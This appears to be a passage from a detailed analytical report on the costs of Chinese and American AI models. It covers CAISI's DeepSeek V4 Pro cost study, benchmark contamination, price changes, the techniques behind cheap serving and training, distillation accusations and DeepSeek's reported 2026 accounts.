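To choose a model for comparison, CAISI dropped every American model that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks, then every one that cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. A model with expensive tokens can still be cheap per task if it uses few of them, as Grok 4.5 did against GLM-5.2, but the second filter would remove such a model before CAISI measured its cost per task. A wider search could have found a cheaper American rival but could not have improved DeepSeek's result, so the filter probably favoured DeepSeek.

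V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini appear to be closely matched in ability. CAISI estimates ability with item response theory, a method from exam scoring. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini 749, so V4 Pro's odds on a given task are only a third higher, and the margins of error overlap. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's strongest model in the study, scored 1260, so its odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's.

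DeepSeek would dispute that match. Its own technical report put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. If that were right, the natural opponent would be an Opus model, and Anthropic's output price for Opus 4.7 that April was seven times V4 Pro's undiscounted price. Which opponent is fair depends on which benchmarks one trusts:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 |
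|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 73% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating programs, not public) | 44% | 41% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | No valid result | 63% |

V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the well-known public tests but scored far lower on tests that developers could not prepare their models for. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. Those precautions make GPT-5.4 mini the better model to compare with V4 Pro for unfamiliar work. But a buyer whose work resembles the public tests could get close to Opus 4.6's quality for much less money.

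The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and notes that independent measurements showed a steady gap between the two countries, while CAISI found a growing one. This is a reason for caution about the trend but a weaker objection to the cost result, since an agency determined to belittle DeepSeek would probably not have published a finding that V4 Pro was cheaper on most tests.

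### Which tasks CAISI counted

CAISI calculated costs only for tasks that both models solved, so the costs are for the same results and a model cannot look cheap by giving up early. This method also excludes the difficult tasks. On the cybersecurity benchmark, each model solved 32% of the tasks, so the cost comparison left out at least 68%. On the mathematics benchmarks, where each model scored 90% or more, it included almost all the tasks.

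CAISI left two of the nine benchmarks out of its cost comparison. It excluded PortBench because the test gives partial credit, which CAISI's cost method can't yet handle, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. These were the study's only two uncontaminated benchmarks, so the cost result comes entirely from the kind of test where V4 Pro did best. PortBench would have been especially useful because it was hard for both models and a long programming task can use a lot of tokens.

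Both of CAISI's cost studies concern DeepSeek. In July, CAISI assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2 without comparing costs, and found the same gap between results on public and private tests. Zhipu placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed it level with GPT-5.2, a model six months older. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. Comparing GLM-5.2's price with that of an Opus model therefore overstates Zhipu's discount.

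K3 has a similar problem in at least one field, cybersecurity. In a joint test, the British and American government testers UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. K3 may rival Opus 4.8 at office work, but it would be a weaker product for a security company.

### The 2026 result at DeepSeek's later prices

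CAISI used V4 Pro's undiscounted prices of $1.74 for new input, $0.0145 for cached input and $3.48 for output. GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50. V4 Pro was more than twice as expensive for new input, 81% cheaper for cached input and 23% cheaper for output, which helps explain why neither model was cheaper in every test.

When CAISI published, DeepSeek was already charging a quarter of the prices CAISI used. CAISI reasonably ignored the discount, which was due to end on 5 May, but DeepSeek later made it permanent and kept it until August. All three token prices fell by 75%, so the costs can be recalculated without guessing the mix of tokens. With the discount, V4 Pro's best result goes from costing 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini to 88% less, and its worst from 41% more to 65% less. V4 Pro was therefore cheaper on all seven benchmarks for about three and a half months.

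The August increase changed the three prices by different amounts, so its effect depends on the task. Five of the seven benchmarks consist of science and mathematics questions with short prompts. Nearly all their cost is output, so the change in the output price is a fair guide. The other two benchmarks involve agents, and the coding job from the price comparison (10 million cached, 1 million new and 0.2 million output tokens) is a better guide for them. That job would cost $2.40 on GPT-5.4 mini.

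| V4 Pro's prices | Best result against GPT-5.4 mini | Worst result | Coding job |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, undiscounted, as CAISI used | 53% less | 41% more | $2.58 |
| With the 75% discount, to 16 August | 88% less | 65% less | $0.65 |
| From 17 August, peak | about 47% less | about 60% more | $2.55 |
| From 17 August, off-peak | about 73% less | about 20% less | $1.28 |

The last two rows treat the best and worst results as if they came from question benchmarks. At peak hours, V4 Pro would have returned to roughly the position CAISI measured, slightly worse for long answers and about the same for the coding job. GPT-5.4 mini would have been cheaper on any benchmark where V4 Pro's lead had been under 12%. At other hours, V4 Pro would have kept a clear lead.

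By then GPT-5.4 mini was probably the wrong model to compare with V4 Pro. At the end of July OpenAI had cut GPT-5.6 Luna's output price to $1.20, well below even V4 Pro's off-peak price of $1.98. If Luna was as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek had lost its cost advantage on long answers, unless Luna used many more tokens. Once DeepSeek began sending V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, CAISI's token counts were for a model that customers were no longer getting.

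A controlled test goes out of date quickly even without such changes. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. V4 Pro's best result in CAISI's study was a cost 53% lower, equivalent to less than four months of progress at that rate. An American developer that released a new small model in the late summer could have closed the gap just by keeping pace with the trend.

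### The autumn models

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, cost $2.11 per task on the version of the index then in use, according to Artificial Analysis. It produced 150 million output tokens, compared with a median of 87 million. It was still wordy relative to other models, but slightly less so than K3.

Claude Opus 5.5 still cost 2.8 times as much as Kimi, 송 (2026) reported on the Korean news site Wikitree, which implies about $5.90 for Opus. Moonshot's posted prices were half of Anthropic's, but the difference in cost was larger because Opus 5.5 at its highest setting apparently used about 40% more tokens than Kimi. Heavy token use depends on the model and its settings, and occurs with American models too.

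Kimi does worse against OpenAI. GPT-6.1 Sol and K3.1 Pro had the same posted prices in October, so any difference in cost per task comes from the tokens each model uses. According to Artificial Analysis, Sol scored 55 on the revised index at $1.27 per task, and Kimi scored 46. Kimi's cost of $2.11 per task comes from the older version and isn't directly comparable. But the revision seems to have made the tests more expensive to run, since the cost for Opus 5.5 rose from about $5.90 to $10.04. If Kimi's cost rose in the same proportion, it would be about $3.60, nearly three times Sol's. This is a rough estimate, but Kimi would still cost more than Sol unless its cost per task fell sharply on the revised index.

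The cheapest Chinese models had fallen further behind in ability. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 both scored 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36. The gap varied by task. V4.1 Flash solved 28% of the tasks in a private coding test, where Opus 5.5 led with 46%. On a set of scientific tasks, it solved 13%, while GPT-6 Astra led with 63%.

V4.1 Flash was still much cheaper than an Opus model. In October, Anthropic charged $20 for Opus 5.5's output and DeepSeek charged $0.60 off-peak for V4.1 Flash's, so V4.1 Flash would have to write about 33 times as many tokens for its output to cost as much. It competed mainly with small American models, and by November no Chinese model was on Artificial Analysis' cost frontier.

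### Errors, checking and real work

The cost of a benchmark run covers tokens and nothing else. For many businesses tokens are a small part of the cost of using a model. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose adding the cost of waiting and the cost of mistakes:

total cost = token cost + (price of delay × time taken) + (price of an error, if the answer is wrong)

Zellinger and Thomson compared reasoning models, which cost more and take longer, with ordinary models on difficult mathematics questions. The cost of a mistake here is the amount a user would pay to avoid it. When time didn't matter, the reasoning models were better value once a mistake cost more than one cent. When waiting cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that businesses automating serious work should usually use the strongest model available.

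CAISI's scores show where that advice applies. On SWE-Bench Verified, GPT-5.5 solved 81% of the tasks and V4 Pro solved 74%, so V4 Pro failed on seven more tasks per hundred. Suppose GPT-5.5 cost $1 more per task. The extra $100 per hundred tasks would be worth paying if each failure cost more than about $14, or about 15 minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. On the cybersecurity tasks, where the gap was 39 points, the threshold would be under $3. V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini failed about equally often on both sets of tasks, so the choice between them would depend on the token bill.

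Where mistakes are very expensive, small savings on tokens hardly matter. Zellinger and Thomson calculated from malpractice claims that an error in medical diagnosis costs about $333. At launch, K3 cost 9 cents less per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, and one additional wrong diagnosis in every 3,700 would cancel that saving.

The Decoder makes the opposite case, that a "good enough" model at a low price may suit many buyers better than the best one. Both positions can be right for different work. Cheap tokens are a real advantage when software can test the answer automatically, because an error then costs little more than another attempt, but not when a person has to find the error. As The Decoder also notes, companies lack reliable ways to measure the return on a model once they include the cost of training staff and checking for errors, so few know how much an error costs them.

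Checking also costs money when the answer is right. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour and spends five minutes on each result, checking adds $5 to every task. Adding this to the token cost raises the total from $0.95 to $5.95 for K3 and from $2.75 to $7.75 for Claude Fable 5, so K3's discount shrinks from 65% to 23%. K3 would lose that discount if its results took two minutes longer to check than Claude Fable 5's.

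Artificial Analysis pays for its whole test suite whether or not the model succeeds, so its costs include failed attempts more often than those calculated by CAISI's method. But it doesn't retry failed tasks until they succeed, as a customer might. It also runs the leading models at or near their highest effort settings, while many customers choose a lower one to save money. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 20 points lower at its lowest setting than at its highest. Half-price batch processing and private contracts can also change what customers pay, and these discounts don't necessarily favour the developer with the lower posted price.

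Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (Dubach, 2026) records a real programming session on K3 that cost $7.18; the same tokens would have cost more at Anthropic's prices for Opus. Dubach warns that this was not a controlled comparison. Opus would have read different files, written a different amount and perhaps finished in fewer steps, so multiplying K3's tokens by Opus's prices ignores the difference in token use that a test should measure. Dubach still preferred Opus for difficult coding decisions.

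The cost of a task also depends on its language. The Intelligence Index is mainly in English, so its costs are a poor guide to what a company in Shanghai would pay to have Kimi or GLM handle its correspondence in Chinese.

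## Technical reports on the cost of training and running models

Customers' bills don't show what a developer spends on a task, but several Chinese developers give outsiders some of this information by releasing their models' weights and long technical reports. DeepSeek's reports are especially detailed, and this section draws mostly on two of them, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Anyone can check the size and design of these models by downloading them, but the cost of computing is harder to check.

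### Using part of the model for each token

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. In a dense model, every parameter is used to process every token. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 257 small sub-networks called experts. One of them processes every token. A router scores the other 256 for each token, and only the eight with the highest scores process it. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, which takes about one-eighteenth of the computation that a dense model of the same size would need.

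DeepSeek made V4 even sparser. V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, or about one in 33, and V4 Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion, or about one in 22.

The 18-fold figure overstates the practical reduction in computation, because a dense model would not need 671 billion parameters to match V3. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that training V3 took 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B and 394 billion for Alibaba's dense 72-billion-parameter Qwen. V3's base model beat both on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek ran, so the practical reduction was about tenfold compared with Llama and only 1.6-fold compared with Qwen.

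This design saves computation but not memory. A server has to keep all 671 billion parameters in memory because the router may pick any expert for the next token. Serving V3 cheaply therefore requires many chips and enough customers to keep them busy.

### Keeping track of long texts

To generate each new token, a model uses the KV cache, which stores numbers it calculated for every earlier token. The cache grows with the text, and in a long conversation the chip can spend more time reading the cache from memory than doing arithmetic.

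DeepSeek-V3 compresses its key-value cache, the data it stores about earlier tokens. It stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, at two bytes each, for a total of 70 kilobytes per token. Llama 3.1 405B stores 516 kilobytes per token. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3's cache takes up 7 gigabytes and Llama's takes up 52. A smaller cache leaves room on the same chips for more customers, so each one costs less to serve.

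V4 also compresses the length of the text, using two methods in alternating layers:

- One kind of layer merges every four tokens into a single entry. A small, cheap index then scores all the entries, and V4 Pro reads only the best 1,024. In a text of a million tokens, that means 1,024 of 250,000 entries.
- The other kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all of them, or about 7,800 entries for a million tokens.

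Both kinds also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent text usually matters most.

DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed. For V4 Flash the figures are 10% and 7%. These savings apply to the longest texts V4 accepts, so they matter most for agents with long histories. On a short question, V4 Pro may need more computation than V3.2, because it uses 49 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion.

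### Low precision, stored text and large batches

Developers have usually trained language models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy arithmetic in 8 bits, which in theory doubles the speed and saves memory. Rounding errors can build up at this lower precision and spoil the training. To limit this, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that one extreme value could not distort all the others, and kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the 8-bit version's training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

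DeepSeek's V4 stores most of its experts' parameters in 4 bits each. This saves memory but not calculation time, because current chips process the 4-bit parameters no faster than 8-bit ones. DeepSeek thinks future chips could do this arithmetic a third more efficiently.

Some customers save more because DeepSeek reuses earlier computation. When a request begins with text that DeepSeek has recently processed, its servers read the compressed entries back from disk instead of calculating them again. This helps explain how DeepSeek could charge 120 times less for V4 Pro's cached input than for new input in July 2026. The method makes a very low price possible, but DeepSeek still decides what to charge, and it raised the cached-input price twelvefold in August.

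Large batches lower costs because many customers' tokens can share one load of an expert's parameters from memory. A chip has to load those parameters before using them, and when only a few tokens need the expert, the loading takes longer than the arithmetic. DeepSeek generated V3's answers on units of at least 320 chips, with one expert on each chip, and usually sent each expert up to 256 tokens at a time.

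Filling such a unit takes a lot of traffic. Each token goes to eight of the 256 experts, so each expert processes about one token in 32. Giving every expert a batch of 256 tokens would take about 8,200 conversations at once. V4 Pro sends each token to six of 384 experts, so the same batch would take about 16,400.

The cost per token therefore depends on how many people use the model. A company that runs V4 Pro only for its own staff will probably pay more per token than DeepSeek does, even though the weights are free. A developer with idle chips has a reason to cut prices, since extra customers make every token cheaper to produce. That reason disappears once the chips are fully used, which fits DeepSeek's decision to charge more at peak hours.

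### What American laboratories also use

American developers use these methods too. Google researchers wrote some of the earlier papers on mixtures of experts that DeepSeek cites, and Google described Gemini 1.5 Pro as a mixture of experts in 2024. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token and stores most of them in roughly 4 bits. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have built-in support for scaling numbers in small groups. Anthropic and OpenAI charge less for cached input, which shows that they also reuse processed text.

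Better serving software is also freely available to any developer or host. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites vLLM, an open-source program that manages the cache more efficiently and raises the amount of work a server can do by two to four times.

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that American laboratories knew V3's main techniques but had little incentive to economise. The cloud companies that invested in them also earned money from their computing bills, so high spending suited both sides. Grogan is right that the techniques were public, but the claim about incentives is more doubtful, since a laboratory short of chips gains from efficiency whoever its investors are.

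American developers rarely publish the size of their flagship models, so outsiders can't tell how much cheaper DeepSeek's models are to run. A LessWrong post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, guesses that Claude Opus 4.8 uses 650 billion parameters per token, compared with about 50 billion for most open-weight models. If so, Opus 4.8 does roughly 13 times as much computation per token as DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Most of DeepSeek's cost advantage would then come from selling a smaller model, which would also help explain why V4 Pro did worse on unfamiliar tasks.

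### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.576 million

The best-known cost figure for a Chinese model is the $5.576 million that DeepSeek gave for training V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the total hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour for each chip.

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
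| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Training used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and the whole run would have taken about 57 days on that cluster.

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours for V3 are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of V3's size and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, within about 10% of DeepSeek's number. It estimates the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumes a lower price for computing. V3's low cost does not require an implausible breakthrough, though this calculation would not reveal whether DeepSeek had trained V3 on far more text than it reported.

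Taboga explains that the $294,000 reported for R1 covers only reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model improves through trial and error. R1 started from V3's base model, and the two together cost about $5.9 million to train, so the $294,000 figure leaves out about 95% of the computing.

Both figures also leave out most of what it takes to produce such a model:

- **Earlier research.** DeepSeek explicitly excludes its previous experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.
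- **Failed runs.** DeepSeek says V3's final run never had to go back to an earlier point, but any attempts it abandoned before then would count as earlier research.
- **Staff.** A rent per chip-hour contains no researchers' salaries.
- **Owned hardware.** DeepSeek had a cluster to pay for all year, whether or not a final run was using it.
- **Other models.** Post-training cost only $10,000 partly because V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, whose cost is not in the table.

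As a rough calculation, renting 2,048 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $35.9 million, and a team of 150 people at $200,000 each would add $30 million. The total is about $66 million, nearly twelve times the published figure, though the assumptions behind it are invented, if modest. Outsiders could rely less on such guesses if laboratories published how they divide their computing between different uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of this kind, meant to help the public follow how fast AI is developing.

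### American training costs on the same basis

DeepSeek's figure is comparable only with American figures that also cover a single training run. Taboga cites estimates from Stanford's AI Index of $79 million for GPT-4, $192 million for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B. These estimates cover only computing, but they may assume a different price per chip-hour from DeepSeek's.

Training Llama took 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), and the model performed about as well as DeepSeek's V3 or worse. Llama seems to have cost 30 times as much as V3, but it used only 11 times as many chip-hours. At DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour, it would have cost $62 million. Nearly two thirds of the apparent gap in dollars comes from pricing an hour of computing differently, though the H100 is also a somewhat better chip.

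Anthropic gave a lower figure for a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released a month after R1. In a message that Willison (2025) quoted, the company told the business professor Ethan Mollick that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, Anthropic spent four to nine times as much as DeepSeek reported for V3.

Grogan finds a thousandfold gap, but this compares the cost of R1, a finished model, with a forecast for much larger ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in April 2024 that training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. At the time, he put the cost of a frontier model at about $100 million.

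Counting operations measures training in a way that doesn't depend on chip prices. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. For V3, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The same rule gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4 Pro, which DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens. At V3's cost per operation, V4 Pro's pre-training would have cost about $16 million. This estimate excludes later training stages, which would add to the cost.

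In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. He added that outsiders tend to overestimate Anthropic's computing (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). His statement accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the limit covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

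| Model | Operations in training | Multiple of V3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | about 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 30 |
| GPT-4.5 (outside estimate) | about 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 115 |

Most Claude models of 2026 therefore took at most about ten times as much computing as V4 Pro, and some may have taken only a few times as much. A reply to backslashN's post points out that the largest models, Fable and Mythos, could be exceptions that went over the limit.

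The disclosure also suggests that the guess about Opus 4.8 is a little high. Training a model with 650 billion active parameters on as much text as V4 Pro used would take about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Either Anthropic used less text, Opus 4.8 is smaller than guessed, or it is one of the exceptions.

### Does architecture explain a 63-fold gap?

Du compares the estimated $340 million cost of GPT-4.5 with $5.4 million for DeepSeek's V3 and attributes the 63-fold difference to architecture. Du argues that American and Chinese developers pay about the same per operation, so DeepSeek must have saved money by needing fewer operations.

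According to Du's figures, GPT-4.5 used 115 times as many operations as V3, but each operation cost DeepSeek about 1.8 times as much as it cost OpenAI, so the overall cost gap is roughly 63-fold (115 / 1.8). All of DeepSeek's saving therefore came from using less computing. Architecture isn't necessarily the cause, though, because a smaller model trained on less text also uses less computing.

V3's mixture-of-experts design can explain only part of the difference. A dense model with all of V3's 671 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 18 times V3's total but a sixth of GPT-4.5's. The remaining factor of about six must come from GPT-4.5 being larger or being trained on more text. Attributing the factor of 18 to V3's design assumes that GPT-4.5 is dense, and OpenAI has not published its design. If GPT-4.5 is also a mixture of experts,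 size and training data could explain nearly the whole difference.

GPT-4.5 is also a poor choice to represent American models. It was larger and generally more capable than V3, and it used nearly four times the computing limit that Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models. By Grogan's account, OpenAI used less computing to pre-train GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5. The cost of GPT-4.5 is uncertain too. Grogan's estimate of about $500 million would widen the gap with DeepSeek from 63-fold to 93-fold.

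Du found an average cost of $2.41 per 10¹⁸ operations for Chinese models and $2.25 for American ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.228), but that does not prove that costs per operation are equal, especially with few models. Du's related analysis of training costs and prices used only 18. The averages are also a poor guide to V3 and GPT-4.5, which cost $1.64 and $0.89 per 10¹⁸ operations, respectively.

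Llama 3.1 405B is a better comparison because it is closer to V3 in ability and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. It needed about ten times as many operations per token as V3 and 11 times as many chip-hours. In this case, architecture explains nearly all of the gap, because Llama is a dense model and V3 is a sparse one, but American laboratories build sparse models too. For models of similar ability, DeepSeek's saving on the final run was probably between fourfold and elevenfold. This is a large advantage, but American developers could reduce it by copying published methods.

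### Chips, electricity and pay

Chinese developers could also have lower costs if they paid less for inputs, but in Du's averages the Chinese cost per operation was 7% higher than the American. Some of the main inputs raise Chinese developers' relative costs, while others lower them.

Export controls on chips probably raise Chinese developers' costs. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had adapted to comply with the 2022 rules. DeepSeek had to set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to move data between chips, leaving 15% fewer for calculation. Better chips would probably have reduced that loss but not eliminated it.

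Slow connections between chips also limit how fast a model can respond. Zhao and colleagues calculated that V3 could generate at most 67 tokens a second for each user on chips linked by an ordinary 400-gigabit network. On Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system that links 72 chips much more closely, the theoretical limit was about 1,200. Real systems fall well short of both numbers, but a developer with the better hardware can sell faster responses than rivals without it.

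Computing makes up most of the cost of a training run, so the total rises almost in proportion to the price of renting chips. At $3 per GPU-hour instead of $2, DeepSeek-V3's final run would have cost $8.4 million. A chip shortage can also hurt a developer even if its rent stays the same, by forcing it to turn customers away. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were.

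The controls may also have lowered costs by giving Chinese researchers a stronger reason to use less computing power. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, China's research shifted towards topics such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. The timing is consistent with the controls causing the shift, but interest in cheaper models was also growing for commercial reasons.

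Huawei's Ascend processors offer a way around the shortage. DeepSeek tested part of V4's serving software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The software does calculations while data is still moving between chips, and it ran ordinary workloads 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as a version without this overlap. The test shows that an important part of V4 can run on Huawei's chips, but it compared two versions of the software, so it doesn't show whether Huawei's chips are cheaper per token than Nvidia's. For now, Huawei is likely to contribute to lower prices mainly by adding to the supply of chips.

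Cheap electricity lowers Chinese developers' costs only slightly. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs 12 cents an hour, or 6% of the $2 rent. At that rate, V3's whole training run would have used about $335,000 worth of electricity. Halving the electricity price, whether through cheap generation or a subsidy, would save only 3% of the total cost. A less efficient chip could cancel that saving. If a Huawei system needed two and a half times as much electricity for the same work, the power would cost 15 cents instead of 12, even at half price.

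Chinese laboratories probably pay their researchers less than American ones do. For illustration, a laboratory with 150 researchers would save $60 million a year by paying each of them $200,000 instead of $600,000. That saving is more than ten times the published cost of V3. Lower pay can help a laboratory survive on low prices because it reduces the cost of developing a model, but it hardly changes the cost of serving each additional token.

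### What distillation could save

Distillation could also reduce the cost of development. DeepSeek openly uses it with its own models. For V4, it first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then trained a single student model to match them. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token closer to the specialists'. This combines the specialists' abilities in one model, but DeepSeek still had to pay for the research and training that produced them.

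American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of training on the outputs of models that a competitor paid to develop. Soon after R1 appeared, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. US agencies have since made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, as Osmonbekov reported.

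When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model could contain text written by other companies' models. DeepSeek's reply concerns only R1 and OpenAI, so it does not address Anthropic's later accusation.

Anthropic's figures, if correct, are evidence that the companies collected a lot of Claude's output. They don't show how much the resulting models improved, or how much money the companies saved. Copying from a competitor's API also gives the new model less information to learn from than DeepSeek's internal method, because the API usually supplies the text without the full set of probabilities behind it.

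If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 output tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the amount of text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. At $25 per million tokens, that text would have cost only $800,000. A small amount can still be valuable, because worked solutions to hard problems are expensive to produce in other ways and developers need far fewer of them than of ordinary web pages.

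Distillation is unlikely to explain why V3's published training cost was so low. Pre-training accounted for 96% of the chip-hours, and a company that copies a competitor's answers still has to pay for that stage. Distillation would mainly reduce costs that the $5.576 million excludes, such as experiments and expert-written examples. The savings of hundreds of millions of dollars that McGuire estimates would have to come from those excluded costs, and no published accounts show whether DeepSeek would otherwise have spent that much.

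Distillation can also reduce running costs indirectly, if it makes a small model good enough to replace a larger one, though the small model may not do as well on unfamiliar problems. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 did worse on CAISI's private tests than on public ones, possibly because distillation taught them to imitate answers to familiar kinds of question. But training heavily on practice questions could produce the same pattern without any copying from a competitor.

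## Company accounts and public support

Whether a developer sells below cost depends on which costs count. In early 2026 DeepSeek seems to have charged its API customers far more than it spent on serving them, yet it lost money overall.

### DeepSeek's accounts for early 2026

The best figures come from 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that covers January to July 2026. It relies on reports by The Information and Bloomberg, which cited unnamed people. DeepSeek did not comment, and the figures are not audited.

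DeepSeek's gross margin was reportedly 82.9% on API sales and 44.6% overall. The rows marked "implied" follow from the other figures by arithmetic.

| January to July 2026 | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 475 |
| Cost of serving users (implied) | 263 |
| Gross profit (implied) | 212 |
| Other costs, less any other income (implied) | 927 |
| Net loss | 715 |
| Spending on AI infrastructure | about 11,000 |

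At about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the revenue was $71 million and the infrastructure spending $1.6 billion.

The two gross margins differ probably because DeepSeek also serves people who pay nothing. Serving API customers cost 17.1 yuan for every 100 yuan they paid. Even if they had supplied all the revenue, serving them would have cost only 81 million yuan, so at least 182 million yuan of the total cost must have gone on something else, most likely the free chatbot.

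Research, training and salaries cost far more than the gross profit of 212 million yuan, so the company made a net loss.

DeepSeek has not yet recorded most of the 11 billion yuan of infrastructure spending as a cost. The spending covers rented servers and purchased chips, and a company spreads the price of a chip over the years it expects to use it. If DeepSeek bought chips for 10 billion yuan and expected them to last five years, it would record a cost of 2 billion yuan a year. Its recorded costs for these seven months totaled about 1.2 billion yuan (the revenue plus the loss), so they can include at most about a tenth of the infrastructure spending, unless DeepSeek had a lot of other income.

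A cost of 2 billion yuan a year would be almost two and a half times DeepSeek's annualized revenue in early 2026. The part spent on inference will lower the gross margin unless sales grow quickly.

Sales may be rising quickly. The Information reported in July that DeepSeek's revenue was running at $400 million to $500 million a year, or $33 million to $42 million a month. One month at that rate is about half of what DeepSeek took in over the seven months, so both reports can be right only if sales jumped near the end of that period.

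On average, DeepSeek sold API access for well above the cost of serving it, even though its 75% discount on V4 Pro applied for about half of the period. But it did not cover its full costs, and with the same usage it would have needed prices two and a half times as high to break even. In August, V4 Pro's output price rose by about that factor off-peak and by more at peak, but V4.1 Flash undid much of the increase within weeks.

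The 82.9% margin is an average over several models, so DeepSeek could have lost money on V4 Pro and made it back on the much smaller V4 Flash. The margin would also be overstated if High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, supplied chips for less than the market rent. But the discount would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If serving API customers actually cost twice the recorded amount, the margin would still be 66%.

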